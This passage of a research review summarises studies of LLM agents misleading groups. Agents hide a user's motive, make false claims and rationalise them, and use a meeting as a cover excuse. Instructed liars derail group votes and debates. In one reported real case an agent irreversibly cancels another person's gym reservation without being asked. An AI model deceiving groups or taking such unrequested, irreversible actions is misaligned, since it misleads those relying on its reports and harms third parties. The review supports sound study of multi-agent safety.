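| Instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Only misdirected |
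|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The general instruction protected the secret better but raised the share of agents that misled the group from 59 to 76 percent. So an instruction that most people would consider reasonable can make an agent's stated reasons less reliable. But most agents misled the group even without the instruction, so it wasn't the only cause.

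Most agents also withheld a fact directly relevant to the decision, that both women were unprepared for the task without Bob. Only 25 percent mentioned it when they had no confidentiality instruction, and only 12 percent did under the general instruction. The agents' goal of avoiding Bob probably explains more of these omissions than the instruction does.

About 30 of 100 agents made false claims, whether or not they were told never to lie on their user's behalf. In the main experiment, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims had first noted in their reasoning that the claim was false, but 18 of those 20 then gave reasons to dismiss the doubt. A designer who relies on an agent's own judgment of whether it is lying would therefore miss many false claims.

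In a second experiment, Alice's agent had a ready-made excuse for avoiding Bob. A colleague asked for a meeting at the only time Bob was free, so the agent could accept and then say that Alice was busy. GPT-5.6 Sol presented this meeting as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the meeting, so the excuse probably came from the motive rather than a misunderstanding of the calendar. The confidentiality instruction was stricter than in the main experiment, which may explain part of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the two experiments.

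All the results come from one scenario, which Taraz and colleagues designed to discourage honesty, so they don't show how often agents deceive in general. But they show how the advice to treat silence as bad news can go wrong. A group that followed it would conclude that Alice's agent was hiding a weakness in her skills, when it was mainly protecting a confidence. Pressing an agent for a reason can also turn an honest refusal into a false explanation. A group could instead let agents say that they have a reason they cannot share, and ask someone with access to the private information to check it.

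The agents also often failed to reach a decision. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work, because in most runs neither agent gave in.

### One liar among five agents

In the remaining two studies, researchers instructed an agent to mislead. In the first, *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, but there were always three agents who could together reconstruct the whole sequence. One agent, the key witness, had seen the last move. In half of the runs it was honest, and in the other half it was told to keep the group from finding the object.

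The agents heard one another's testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted privately. Yan and colleagues scored the votes against the object's known location. They left out the key witness's vote in both conditions, so that a correct majority required at least three of the other four. They tested 120 stories with each of three models:

| Result of the final vote | Honest key witness | Deceptive key witness |
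|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| No correct majority | 27.5% | 85.8% |

When the witness was honest, most failures were votes that reached no consensus. When it was deceptive, the majority voted for the false location it had suggested in about half of the failures, and the rest ended without consensus. A deceptive witness can therefore harm a group by creating doubt as well as by persuading it.

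Grok-4.5 had the highest share of correct majorities with an honest witness and the lowest with a deceptive one, a fall of 79 percentage points. A developer who tests a group only with honest agents could therefore choose the model that is most vulnerable to a liar.

The fall combines the effects of hearing a false report and losing the key witness's true one. Comparing the two conditions can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that a false report from a less important agent would do as much damage.

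But further results show that the false report itself influenced agents, who adopted it more readily than the corresponding true testimony and repeated it to one another. When the deceiver left the discussion, honest agents continued to spread its claim. A group that removes a liar would therefore also have to trace and withdraw the conclusions that relied on what the liar said. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made false majorities less common but did not help the groups find the right answer.

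### Adversaries in mixed teams

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three agents in which one agent sometimes had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. All three answered the same mathematics or science questions, then read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The questions had known answers, so scoring didn't require judging the agents' intentions.

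In the main comparison, two agents used the model Llama-3.1-70B, and the third varied. By the last round of a set of hard mathematics problems, the honest agents' accuracy was:

| Third agent | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| Another honest Llama | 42% |
| An honest gpt-oss-120b | 71% |
| An adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 22% |

The 71 percent appears to include the added model's own answers, which may be better than Llama's, so it overstates how much the two Llama agents improved. But their peer clearly influenced them. After the first exchange, honest agents changed 12 percent of their answers in the all-Llama group and 44 percent in the group with an adversary. About nine in ten of these changes ended in a wrong answer in both groups, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11 to about 40 percent of all answers.

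These figures bear on whether a group should add a different model when it can't be sure that the model is honest. The risk is worth taking if the chance that it is adversarial is below

gain if honest / (gain if honest + loss if adversarial)

Nilayam and colleagues measure the gain and the loss by the share of changed answers that end up wrong. An honest peer lowers this share by 53.9 percentage points and an adversarial one raises it by only 0.9, which gives a threshold of 98 percent. This threshold is far too high, because the measure leaves out how much more often agents change their answers when an adversary is present. Measured by final accuracy, the gain is 29 points and the loss is 20, so the threshold is 59 percent. A company that would lose more from a wrong answer than it would gain from a right one should set the threshold even lower.

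Nilayam and colleagues also started from groups that already contained an adversary using the same model as the others. They then replaced one of the two honest agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The next table shows how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on questions that all the honest agents had first answered correctly:

| Original model and subject | No adversary | Adversary | Adversary and an honest agent of another model |
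|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The mixed groups lost fewer correct answers to the adversary in all three cases, but diversity may not be the reason. If gpt-oss-120b is harder to mislead than the agent it replaced, adding a stronger model from the same family might have worked as well. The groups were also scored on different sets of questions, because a question counts only if all the honest agents in the group got it right at first.

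Mixing different models in a group probably helps most when the agents can work out the answer for themselves. An agent that solves a mathematics problem has its own reason to reject a wrong solution, but whatever model it uses, an agent that never saw where the object went has no such reason to reject a false claim about its location. Yan and colleagues used the same model for all five agents in a group, so their results don't show whether mixing models would have helped.

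Yan and colleagues used one dishonest agent in a group of five, and Nilayam and colleagues used one in a group of three. The two studies' tasks and measures differ too much for a comparison to show how the damage grows with the number of liars. Qiu and colleagues varied that number in their peer-prediction tests, but they measured payments to the agents rather than the accuracy of a group decision.

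### Deployed systems

All six studies used simulations, so they can't show how often agents mislead groups in actual use, but some of the situations they simulate already exist. Mahmud and colleagues report that hospitals use language-model agents to write insurance claims, and they cite a 2023 figure that 84 percent of health insurers use AI agents to screen claims. Given its date, the figure probably includes many older kinds of AI. Galanis notes that the trading platform Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. These examples show that agents with opposing interests have begun to deal with one another, but they don't show how honestly the agents report.

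Taraz and colleagues describe a case from real use in August 2026, when a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation, which he had not asked for and the agent could not undo. The case shows that an agent may harm others to serve its user without being told to. It doesn't show what happens when a group relies on such an agent's claims, because the agent acted alone.
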